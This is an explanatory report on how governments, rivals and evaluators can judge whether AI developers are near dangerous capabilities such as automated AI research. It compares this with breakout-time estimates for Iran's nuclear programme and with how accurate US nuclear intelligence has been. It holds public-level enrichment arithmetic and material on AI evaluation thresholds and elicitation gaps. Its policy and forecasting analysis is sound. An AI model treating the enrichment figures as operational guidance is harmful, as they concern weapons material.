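# How well outsiders can judge which AI developers are near dangerous capabilities

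## Who the outsiders are and what they can see

Several companies are trying to build AI systems that can do most of the work of AI research without people. Governments, competitors, safety evaluators and the general public want to know whether each company is months or years away from such a system, but almost none of them can examine the company's strongest models.

A dangerous capability is something an AI system can do that could cause or greatly ease mass harm, such as helping to build weapons or carrying out large cyberattacks. Automated research also counts, because a developer that had it might reach the other capabilities much sooner. Developers and governments set thresholds, the stated levels at which they count a capability as dangerous and intend to act. An outsider is anyone who has to judge how near a developer is to such capabilities without free access to its internal systems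 and records. This could be a member of the public, a rival company, an intelligence agency, or an evaluator whom the developer has invited in. These outsiders have very different evidence, and how useful it is depends on how companies build and measure their models.

### How developers build a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Its developer starts with a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In the first stage, called pretraining, the developer trains the network to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of writing and code. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by the chief scientist of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, describes most other techniques in the field as ways of harnessing the intelligence that pretraining produces.

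Developers score pretraining by its loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text that they kept out of the training data. If the text has N fragments, and p is the probability the model gave to each fragment that actually came next, then

loss = −(1/N) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N)

and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that gave every correct fragment a probability of one quarter would have a loss of about 1.39 and a perplexity of 4, the same as a blind choice among four equally likely fragments. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero, so lower is better.

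After pretraining, developers train the model with reinforcement learning. They set it tasks, such as repairing a faulty program, score its attempts, and adjust its parameters so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. This stage can add a lot of ability that pretraining loss does not measure. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little in OpenAI's published loss figures. On this reading, nearly all of OpenAI's progress between the two models came from training after pretraining.

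A company's own staff usually get a finished model before the public does. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) reports that this gap lasts months for the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. During that time the company tests and refines the model, and may also use it for its own work. Anthropic's engineers used Claude Fable 5.2 before its release to complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

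Developers often release a model in stages, and some models are never released. Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to partners on September 30, 2026 and to the public on October 13. Anthropic offers the same underlying model to everybody as Fable and to organisations it has vetted as Mythos. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, so anyone who tests it on those subjects is measuring the safeguards as well as the model.

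### Compute, benchmarks and indexes

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. A common approximation for pretraining a standard network is six times the number of parameters times the number of text fragments it is trained on, so a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion fragments takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Outsiders care about compute because it requires chips, buildings and electricity, which all leave traces. A developer's algorithmic efficiency, which is how much capability it gets from a given amount of compute, leaves far fewer traces.

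A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Once the best models score near the top, the benchmark no longer separates them. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give an example from the strategy video game Slay the Spire. In six months the leading models went from struggling to beat the game at all to winning more than 90% of runs at base difficulty, so telling them apart now requires the harder settings.

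A capability index gets round this by merging many benchmarks into one scale. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, which drew on 41 benchmarks in mid-2026. The statistics come from educational testing, where examiners need to compare pupils who sat different papers. In the model set out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, the expected score of a model on a benchmark is

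score = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability, and σ is a curve that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score one half. Because different models have taken overlapping sets of tests, Epoch can estimate all the Cs and Ds together, even for models that have few tests in common. No dates or compute figures enter the calculation. If the best scores start to climb faster over time, that is evidence of faster progress, one possible cause of which is AI doing AI research.

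By this measure, three American companies led in late 2026. Mantell and Stewart report that in October Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place with a score of 169, and that Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166. By mid-November, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led. The strongest open-weight models, whose parameters anybody can download, come from Chinese developers and trail by some months. On a version of the index for cybersecurity, GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as the best closed models had six or seven months earlier, though some scores on that version rest on only a few tests.

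A model's rank on an index doesn't settle whether it can automate research. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none, including the two index leaders, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. Results also depend on which abilities are tested. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) used 206 tasks from eleven fields, including AI self-improvement. They ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but judged it bad at software engineering. An outsider who wants to know about automated research has to decide which of these abilities it depends on, and people disagree about that.

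### What each outsider has to go on

**The public** can use released models, test them and read what companies choose to publish. Researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and their risks, can learn a good deal from public models alone. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested such models on the skills AI research needs. They concluded that the models are gaining those skills fast and that those skills are becoming harder to measure.

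Companies occasionally publish internal data too. In November 2026 OpenAI released the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, measured on a held-out sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the figures and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Outsiders can tell from this that something in OpenAI's pretraining has sped up, but they cannot use it to predict when research will be automated, because nobody has a reliable table of which abilities appear at which loss. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, remarked that no one on Earth had predicted it.

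**A rival company** has all of this plus its own experience. It knows what its own models could do at each stage of training, what it achieved with a given quantity of chips, and which research ideas failed. It may also have hired people from the other firm. But judging by what developers take care to protect, there is much it cannot see. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI hesitated to publish its loss figures because they give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands. Even with those figures, a rival cannot directly compare them with its own, because companies split text into fragments by different rules and train on different data, and both choices affect the loss.

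**An intelligence agency** can also use secret methods such as intercepting messages, recruiting employees and breaking into computer networks. Two incidents that AI Frontiers recounts suggest that these could work. In 2023, a hacker with no known ties to a foreign government got into OpenAI's internal communications and took information about how its researchers design models. In July 2025, a US government staffer accidentally leaked access to at least 52 internal models at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. An intelligence agency could presumably do at least as well, but it would then have to make sense of what it took without anyone from the company to explain it.

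An agency of the developer's own government can also ask the developer directly. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests some models before release, under voluntary arrangements. But AI Frontiers described American policymakers in 2025 as unable to track the capabilities emerging inside American companies.

**An invited evaluator** sees the most. METR spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) lists the material: internal performance data on released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing figures, employee surveys and about 15 interviews. In mid-October, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that METR researchers were getting the same access to internal systems as employees. However, METR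 did not have unrestricted use of Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models for the study.

Its best estimate was that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their earlier pace, with a range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. This estimate is rather uncertain, and it measures only the pace of improvement, not how far Anthropic is from a model that could run most of the company's research.

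METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from helping other developers. So the public can read METR's conclusions but has to take much of the evidence for them on trust.

Access to non-public material does not always give evaluators enough evidence either. METR (2026) had such access in an earlier review, of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, and still found the company's evidence inadequate. It agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low, but it relied partly on its own tests and partly on information available to anyone, namely that nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field of research.

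### Why weapons programmes are the usual comparison

States have been guessing at one another's weapons programmes since the 1940s, and the nuclear cases are the best documented. A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, which can sustain an explosive chain reaction. A state can get this material by enriching uranium or by producing plutonium. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% of the isotope uranium-235, and centrifuges can raise that share to between 3% and 5% for most power reactors, or to around 90% for a bomb. Plutonium forms in reactor fuel, and the state must then separate it chemically from the spent fuel.

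The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that promise through safeguards, a system of material accounts, seals, cameras and inspections. American intelligence agencies also make their own judgements. The most formal are National Intelligence Estimates, written assessments that the agencies agree among themselves. The government has declassified many of the older ones.

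The comparison with nuclear weapons programmes appeals for three reasons. Those programmes are secret, as the most advanced AI work largely is. Both also rely on facilities with ordinary civilian uses. A centrifuge plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material, and a data centre can serve paying customers or train a dangerous model. Finally, mistakes in either direction are harmful. Failing to spot a programme that is close to a dangerous capability leaves other states unprepared, while a false alarm can help to cause a war, as it did in Iraq in 2003.

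The nuclear record is useful mainly because outsiders often learn later what a state really had. Archives open, governments confess, or inspectors visit the sites after a defeat, and historians can then compare the old estimates with the facts. With enough cases, they can also check calibration, which is how closely the probabilities analysts stated match how often the predicted events happened. No comparable record exists yet for AI developers, who seldom publish what their best internal model could do on a given date.

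The comparison with nuclear programs is weaker in other respects. AI developers are mostly private firms that need customers and investors, so they advertise progress that a government would hide, and they may exaggerate it. A state has to produce fissile material gradually, which lets analysts estimate its breakout time, meaning how long it would take to make enough for one weapon after deciding to do so. But a trained model is a file that a thief can copy, so a developer that looked years behind could catch up by stealing one.

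Nuclear programmes also test their weapons. An explosion shakes the ground and can scatter radioactive debris that other countries' instruments detect, and after it few people doubt that the state has the bomb. Even people who read the same documents haven't agreed on an equivalent event for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers models that Anthropic had in July 2026. METR had read the private version of Anthropic's report and agreed that catastrophic risk from those models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

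## What it means to be near a dangerous capability

When someone says that a state is near a nuclear weapon, or that a company is near automated research, they may be answering any of four questions. Does the actor already have the capability? Could it get the capability with the people, equipment and materials it has? Is it trying to get it? If it is trying, or started now, how soon would it succeed?

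An actor is often near a dangerous capability in one sense but not in another. The Arms Control Association's *SECTION 1*, a background briefing on Iran, describes a government that built up as much nuclear technology as it could for an ostensibly peaceful programme while leaving open the political decision to make weapons. Iran had no bomb and could probably have built one, but perhaps had not decided to. Two analysts could agree on all of these facts and still disagree about whether Iran was near a bomb.

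Knowing that an AI developer is not trying to build a dangerous capability is little help in judging how close it is to having one. A state has to decide to make weapon-grade uranium, but a company that mainly wants a model to be better at programming can end up with one that is also good at breaking into computers. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports large gains in both skills in early tests of its model Astra.

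### Iran's breakout time

Breakout time measures only how soon a state could produce the fissile material for a weapon. The calculation starts from the amount of material, for which the IAEA uses a "significant quantity". For highly enriched uranium, this is 25 kg of uranium-235, according to the Washington Institute's *Iranian Nuclear Breakout*. About 27 kg of weapon-grade uranium contains that much.

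Enrichment splits a feed of uranium into a product that is richer in uranium-235 and leftover "tails" that are poorer. If F, P and T are the kilograms of feed, product and tails, and f, p and t are their shares of uranium-235, then

F = P × (p − t) / (f − t)

work = P × V(p) + T × V(t) − F × V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

Engineers measure this work in separative work units, or SWU. Iran Watch, a website that tracks Iran's weapons programmes, has calculated the work needed for five bombs, assuming 20 kg of uranium enriched to 90% for each and tails of 0.3%. Starting from natural uranium, Iran would need 22,425 kg of feed and about 19,460 SWU. Starting from its stock of uranium enriched to "up to" 60%, which Iran Watch cautiously treats as 54%, it would need 167 kg of feed and about 560 SWU, less than 3% as much work. By that stage the centrifuges have removed more than 99%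 of the original material.

The time a plant needs to enrich uranium is the work required divided by the plant's capacity. Iran's first-generation centrifuge, the IR-1, does about 0.8 SWU a year, and Iran Watch assumes 6.6 for the newer IR-6. Iran Watch estimates that a secret plant with 3,132 of Iran's better machines could do about 39 SWU a day. Such a plant would need 15 days to make fuel for five bombs from the 60% stock, or 496 days from natural uranium.

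The same arithmetic roughly reproduces the effect of the 2015 nuclear agreement. Heinonen (2015), in *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*, estimated that producing one significant quantity from natural uranium would take about 5,000 SWU, and counted about 9,000 working IR-1s. At 0.8 SWU a year each, these would take a little over eight months. Iran also had a stock of partly enriched uranium, which brought the usual estimate down to two or three months. The agreement left Iran enriching with 5,060 IR-1s, which would take about 15 months from natural uranium. It also limited the stock to 300 kg, enriched to no more than 3.67%, which is too little for a bomb but would save a couple of months. Published estimates were therefore a year or slightly more.

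The American negotiators had been given a target of one year, according to Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020). They could trade one limit against another to reach it, for instance by allowing Iran more stockpiled uranium but fewer centrifuges.

Different assumptions can produce very different figures from much the same facts. Before the agreement, the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, estimated that Iran could make the uranium for a bomb in only 1.0 to 1.6 months. According to IBTimes UK's *Iran can Make Uranium for Nuclear Bomb in Just One Month*, the group assumed Iran would use its whole stock of nearly 20% uranium.

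The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran's uranium stocks grew. By February 2020 the group's estimate was 3.8 months, with a range of 3.1 to 4.6, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks*. The estimate reached zero in 2022. The Institute's *Iranian Breakout Timeline Now at Zero* cites a stock of 43.1 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, which contains about 26 kg of uranium-235, just over one significant quantity. Yet Army Recognition's *US intelligence says Iran could produce enough uranium for one nuclear bomb* reports that in 2025 US Strategic Command put breakout time at under one week, down from 10 to 15 days. The estimates differ because the Institute counted 60% uranium as usable in a bomb without further enrichment, while Strategic Command counted the days needed to enrich it to weapon grade.

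Outsiders have lacked the numbers for the formula since Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. The IAEA's last estimate of the 60% stock, 440.9 kg, dates from that month, and EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that the agency cannot establish how much remains or where it is. Its inspectors have not returned to the bombed sites. They also have not seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran's enrichment capacity is also uncertain, because the IAEA has not monitored the country's centrifuge production since early 2021. Iran Watch calculates that if Iran secretly made 10% more centrifuges than it installed, it has over 1,300 spare advanced machines.

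### Why breakout time is not time to a weapon

Breakout ends when a state has enough enriched uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges process. Iran would then have to turn the gas into metal, shape the metal into a core, combine it with explosives and other components, and fit the result to a missile. The Arms Control Association's *Appendix D*, a guide to breakout calculations, says these steps would take several months or longer. Estimates made before the 2025 strikes ranged from a few months to two years, according to Iran Watch.

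Adding those months to the breakout time would overstate the total. Engineers can prepare many of the other components while the centrifuges run, and they can do it in small laboratories that are hard to spot. The total is closer to whichever of the two jobs takes longer, plus the time to make the core and assemble the weapon.

The usual definition also assumes that a state would settle for one bomb. The Arms Control Association thinks it very unlikely that Iran would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty for a single untested weapon, and building several would take more enriched uranium and more time. But a bomb may need less uranium than analysts usually assume. Iran Watch allows 16 kg of uranium metal for each core, though some experts think 7 kg would be enough if Iran accepted a smaller explosion.

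Most breakout estimates assume that Iran would use all its known material and equipment, including plants that inspectors watched. American intelligence agencies have long thought that Iran would more likely use secret sites. It would first have to build and equip them, and even Iran Watch's figures for secret sites leave out the time this would take.

### How AI developers define their thresholds

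AI developers have no shared unit like the significant quantity. Each company writes its own thresholds and can revise them.

**Anthropic** has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, for sabotage by AI systems, and for automated research. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July 2026 gives two ways to meet the last of these. One is that its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, which has two conditions:

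- The company must "observe or expect" double the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities. The comparison is with both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest such rate it has seen over at least three generations of models.
- It must be plausible that automation accounts for much of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more chips, and that the trend will lead to still more acceleration.

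Doubling here means making two years' normal progress in one year. Anthropic's example measures progress by effective scale, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If effective scale grows 9-fold in a normal year, it grows 81-fold in a doubled year. This is much harder to reach than a doubling of researchers' productivity, because twice the research effort doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress. Anthropic (2026) clarified the point in April, after readers noticed that the earlier wording allowed either meaning.

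The word "expect" means Anthropic can meet the threshold through a forecast. In a November 2026 securities filing, it said it had done so. An outsider could test every model Anthropic has and still not know whether the company meets this part of the definition.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels and sets two for AI research. A model reaches the acceleration level if Google has used it to speed up AI development and progress has become substantially faster than in the past. It reaches the automation level if it can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost. The framework also covers nearness through lower alert thresholds, which are meant to show when a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment.

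OpenAI tracks AI capabilities in biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Its *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines High capability as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability as one that could open new routes. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. A commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, notes that OpenAI leaves out the details of its tests. The thresholds may also change soon, since Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was rewriting the framework.

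A model could pass one company's threshold but not another's. Google's acceleration level applies only once progress has sped up, while Anthropic's also covers a speed-up that the company expects. Anthropic allows the models to cost up to five times as much as the researchers they replace, but requires them to replace all of its researchers, while Google's automation level refers to a single team.

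What an outsider can check varies a good deal:

| Threshold | Evidence that would settle it | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Critical cybersecurity capability (OpenAI) | Attempts by the unrestricted model to attack many well-defended systems | A good deal for an invited tester, much less for the public |
| Help with known chemical or biological weapons (Anthropic) | Trials of how much the model helps people with basic technical training | Some of it, using harmless substitute tasks and a model without safeguards |
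| Replacement of all research staff (Anthropic) | Records of work and costs inside the company | Very little |
| Faster progress already observed (Anthropic, Google) | Capability over time, and the reasons for any change | The pace of public models, but not how much of it comes from automation |
| Faster progress expected (Anthropic) | The company's internal forecasts | Only what the company discloses |

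Astra illustrates the first row. On August 7, 2026, before releasing the model, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, concludes that Astra meets the Critical threshold. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (Fried, 2026) reports that OpenAI planned to give only a limited group of testers Astra's full cybersecurity abilities. Ordinary users testing the public version would therefore have underestimated the model.

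Even with full access, a developer may struggle to apply its own definition. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of its AI research threshold, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

Anthropic also has to judge other developers from outside. It has promised to delay development as needed if it has or is about to have a model past the automated research threshold and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. But it warns that it often will not have enough information to tell whether these conditions hold.

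### Turning a gap into a date

Suppose, for illustration, that a threshold corresponds to a score on a capability index 10 points above the best public model. Suppose too that the best scores are rising by 14 points a year, roughly the recent pace on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Then

months to threshold = 12 × (gap − internal lead) / points per year

With no internal lead, the remaining time is 12 × 10 / 14, or 8.6 months. If progress is twice as fast, it falls to 4.3 months. If the developer also has an internal model 5 points ahead of its public one, only 5 points remain, which would take 2.1 months. An outsider who knew only the public scores and the old trend would then overestimate the remaining time by a factor of four.

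The position of the threshold matters just as much. If it could be anywhere from 5 to 15 points above the best public model, reaching it at the ordinary pace would take between 4.3 and 12.9 months. A developer with a 5-point internal lead might already have reached it.

The calculation assumes that the trend is steady, that the threshold corresponds to a point on the index, and that the tests accurately measure what the models can do.

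### Is the trend steady?

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) examined progress on four measures. Two were Epoch's own index and the logarithm of METR's time horizon. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. Epoch built the other two measures, one from several mathematics benchmarks and one from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks.

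The choice of data points can affect the result, so Epoch prepared each measure in four ways:

- only models that beat every earlier one
- the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind
- the best score available on each day
- the same daily scores, with straight lines drawn between successive records

The last of these guards against mistaking more frequent releases for faster progress.

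Epoch then fitted eight curves. The simplest was one straight line. Another allowed a bend, and a third used separate lines for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and for other models. The remaining five allowed progress to keep speeding up: a line with a logarithmic term, a quadratic, a power law, an exponential, and a hyperbola, which goes to infinity on a finite date.

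More flexible curves usually fit past data better whether or not they are right, so Epoch judged each curve mainly by how well it predicted the next six months of data. For its own index, it fitted the curves to data up to June 2024 and compared their predictions with later scores. It then added one observation, refitted the curves and repeated the test. It also checked whether removing small parts of the data changed which curve performed best.

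Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. On those three, fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models made a one-off jump, then improved roughly two to three times as fast as the others. On the fourth measure, WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best. WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, and recent training has not focused on those conditions. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change.

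This is good evidence that a single straight line from 2023 onwards would have misled forecasters, but weaker evidence about future progress. Several of the accelerating curves also did well on each measure, so Epoch could not settle on a growth rate, and those curves give different dates for the same threshold. In the example above, if the pace starts at 14 points a year and doubles smoothly over the next twelve months, the developer covers the 10 points in 7.0 months. The three measures on which progress sped up also depend heavily on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and reinforcement learning works well. Progress towards thresholds that depend on other skills may be slower.

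The analysis also came too early to capture the faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss, which began only in February 2026. Few if any models that benefited from it could have been in Epoch's data.

### Thresholds that do not fit on an index, and abilities that tests miss

None of the three companies defines its thresholds as a score on a public index. A cybersecurity threshold depends mostly on a few abilities, so a model could cross it while its overall score barely changed. OpenAI has proposed using perplexity, together with other tests, to judge when a model reaches an agreed limit, but *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not specify the exact threshold.

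A threshold based on the rate of progress does not correspond to a fixed score on an index. In the example, a rise from 14 to 28 points a year might meet Anthropic's definition if automation plausibly caused much of it, regardless of the models' score. Outsiders would also need time to notice the change. After three months, the faster pace would have added 7 points instead of 3.5, a difference about as large as the gap between Google's best model and the two leaders in October 2026.

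Elicitation, meaning how hard testers try to draw out an ability, affects every measurement. A model may do much better with good tools, more computing time or several attempts. Google tries to allow for this in its tests because other people may put far more effort into drawing out dangerous abilities than Google puts into assessing them. It makes an exception for AI research because it does not expect anyone else to work much harder on that than it does. For AI research, it may therefore also use data, which outsiders do not have, on how much its own research has sped up.

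Developers have fallen short on elicitation too. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting a model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. It thought the risk of having seriously underestimated its models was low. Its policy at the time also called for a sixfold safety margin in scale between the models it tested and dangerous ones, but its tests in one domain were not designed to establish that margin. Anthropic said it could not predict such a margin with confidence using its techniques, so it relied on observation and rough predictions.

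## How accurate estimates of nuclear programmes have been

Famous intelligence failures are a poor guide to how often agencies misjudge nuclear programmes, because few people investigate an estimate that turned out right. A better method is to collect many estimates and compare what each one predicted with what historians now know. Some researchers who have done this conclude that American agencies usually exaggerated, while others conclude that they were right at least three times out of four. Much of the disagreement results from differences in which estimates the researchers count.

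### The case that American agencies overestimate

In March 1963 President Kennedy predicted that, without a nuclear test ban, there might be 10 countries with nuclear weapons by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975, according to Realtime1960s' *Following are some highlights from President Kennedy's news conference this evening*. Four countries had them in 1963, and at most seven did by 1975, counting Israel, which has never confirmed having any, and India, which had tested a device but had no arsenal. The Institute for International Science and Technology Policy's *The Next 50 Years of Nuclear Proliferation* (2019) mentions Kennedy when arguing that predictions of nuclear spread have never been easy or accurate.

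American intelligence agencies expected fewer nuclear powers than Kennedy did. Their National Intelligence Estimate of June 1963, the CIA's *Likelihood and Consequences of a Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons Systems* (1963), names eight more countries with the resources to develop nuclear weapons within a decade: China, Israel, India, Japan, Sweden, Canada, Italy and West Germany. The agencies believed that only China had started a weapons programme and that Israel would probably try to make a weapon in the next several years. Those two would have brought the total to six. All eight would have brought it to 12, which is closer to Kennedy's forecast of 10 by 1970. The ability to build a bomb turned out to be a poor guide to which countries would build one. The agencies thought Canada could test a device one to two years after deciding to, sooner than Israel or India, but Canada never built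 one.

*Misunderestimation* (2006), by the political scientists Montgomery and Mount, provides better evidence of exaggeration. They studied American intelligence on 16 of the 25 or so states that have apparently tried to develop nuclear weapons, and found that the United States overestimated programmes much more often than it underestimated them or got them right. According to *Weapons grade*, Koch's 2010 article about Montgomery's research, nine of the 16 were overestimated, including Libya, North Korea and Iran. Montgomery and Mount mainly blame policy. In Montgomery's view, for example, American warnings about North Korea grew more ominous in the early 2000s as relations between the two governments got worse.

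We can't judge from this sample how often the agencies were right overall, because it contains only states that apparently tried to build a bomb. It leaves out the states that the agencies correctly judged not to be trying, and any they wrongly suspected. It also reduces years of estimates about a country to one verdict, and that verdict can change. In 2010 Montgomery doubted American claims that North Korea had a developed programme to enrich uranium with centrifuges. That November, North Korea showed visiting American scientists a centrifuge plant. The plant makes the warnings of 2002 harder to count as an exaggeration, though it doesn't prove they were right.

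### Miller's count of 199 judgements

Miller (2021) scored individual judgements, rather than whole countries, from National Intelligence Estimates written between 1957 and 1966. The judgements concerned whether a country was seeking nuclear weapons or would do so, usually within ten years. The *Online Appendix for “Learning to Predict Proliferation”* counts a judgement as correct if the agencies put the odds above 50% and the event happened in time, or put them below 50% and it didn't. Miller left out 54 judgements, 21% of the total, because words such as "could" or "might" made them impossible to score. Of the remaining 199, 78% were correct.

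That average hides a large change between the 1950s and the 1960s:

| | 1957–58 | 1960–66 |
|---|---|---|
| All judgements that were correct | 21 of 43 (49%) | 135 of 156 (87%) |
| Correct when predicting that a country would seek weapons | 14 of 32 | 43 of 51 |
| Correct when predicting that it would not | 7 of 11 | 92 of 105 |
| False alarms | 18 | 8 |
| Misses | 4 | 13 |

In the late 1950s the agencies overestimated how many countries wanted nuclear weapons. They wrongly judged at least twice that each of Belgium, Canada, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Sweden and West Germany intended to get them. From 1960 they made far fewer such mistakes, and misses outnumbered false alarms. People who disagree about whether the agencies exaggerated can therefore find support in the same documents, depending on which years they choose.

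The result doesn't depend much on how Miller scored the judgements. Historians disagree about when some countries were seeking weapons, so Miller repeated the analysis with another scholar's dates. With those dates, 75% of judgements were correct, and accuracy again improved a lot in the 1960s. A similar estimate from 1974 scored 89%.

Miller concludes that the agencies learned from their early mistakes, and argues against several other explanations for their improved accuracy. Accuracy had already risen by 1960, before Kennedy, who cared more about nuclear spread, succeeded Eisenhower as president. Spy satellites, in use from 1959, mostly photographed countries other than the allies on which the estimates improved. The agencies didn't become vaguer, since the share of judgements that couldn't be scored was slightly higher in the 1950s. Their predictions that a country would seek weapons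 also became more accurate, so the improvement didn't come simply from predicting that nobody would build a bomb.

This is good evidence that the estimates improved, but weaker evidence about why. After allowing for other differences between countries, accuracy rose by 70 percentage points for countries that the government had made intelligence targets in 1958, and by 14 points for the rest. The difference could be due to learning or to collecting more information about the targets.

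The 199 judgements are also not fully independent. The eight countries that the agencies listed in 1963 account for 119 of them, and analysts who misjudged a country one year could easily repeat the mistake the next. The agencies were right in 16 of 20 judgements about Japan and 13 of 15 about China, but in only two of four about France and one of three about South Africa. They were also right in their only judgements about Albania and Denmark, but these were easy cases.

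### Calibration and base rates

Counting judgements as right or wrong ignores how confident the analysts were, so Miller also checked their calibration. In 1957–58, statements coded in Miller's appendix as 75% likely came true 35% of the time, and those coded as certain came true 43% of the time. In 1960–66 the figures were 76% and 94%.

A common measure that rewards both good calibration and telling likely events from unlikely ones is the Brier score:

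Brier score = average of (p − o)²

The score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who answers 50% every time scores 0.25. For countries that were intelligence targets, the agencies scored 0.520 in 1957–58, much worse than answering 50% every time, and 0.065 in 1960–66.

Miller also compares these scores with those of a forecaster who gave every country the base rate for the period, meaning how often the event happened across all the cases. That forecaster would have scored 0.243 in the 1950s and 0.230 in the 1960s. The later estimates therefore contained a lot of information about particular countries.

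Base rates also determine how far to trust an alarm. Suppose that 2% of actors are near a dangerous capability, and that an outsider has a method that catches 90% of those but also gives a false alarm for 10% of the others. Out of 1,000 actors, 20 are near and the method flags 18 of them. It also flags 98 of the 980 that are not near. Only 18 of the 116 alarms are real, or about 16%. In general,

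share of alarms that are real = (b × c) / (b × c + (1 − b) × f)

where b is the base rate, c is the share of real cases the method catches, and f is its false alarm rate. If the base rate were 36%, as it was among Miller's judgements from the 1960s, about 83% of the same method's alarms would be real. An outsider who screens every company that trains large AI models faces a much lower base rate than one who looks only at the few leaders, though nobody knows either figure.

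If a second method with the same error rates flagged the same actor, the chance that the alarm was real would rise from 16% to 62%. This assumes that the two methods make their mistakes independently. If analysts using both lean towards the conclusion their government wants, as Montgomery and Mount think happened, the second alarm raises that chance much less.

The example also shows why overall accuracy can mislead. The method gives the right answer for 900 of the 1,000 actors. Someone who always answered "not near" would be right for 980 but would miss all 20 that are near.

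### India and Argentina

The political scientist Alexander Bollfrass, writing for Good Authority, makes the boldest claim for the agencies' accuracy. Bollfrass calculates that British and American estimates of nuclear programmes were correct well over 90% of the time, while continental European agencies were wrong in half of theirs. Underestimates have been ten times as common as overestimates since the 1960s. These figures are hard to interpret without the base rate of weapons programmes, since an analyst who always reported that a country had none could also be right more than 90% of the time.

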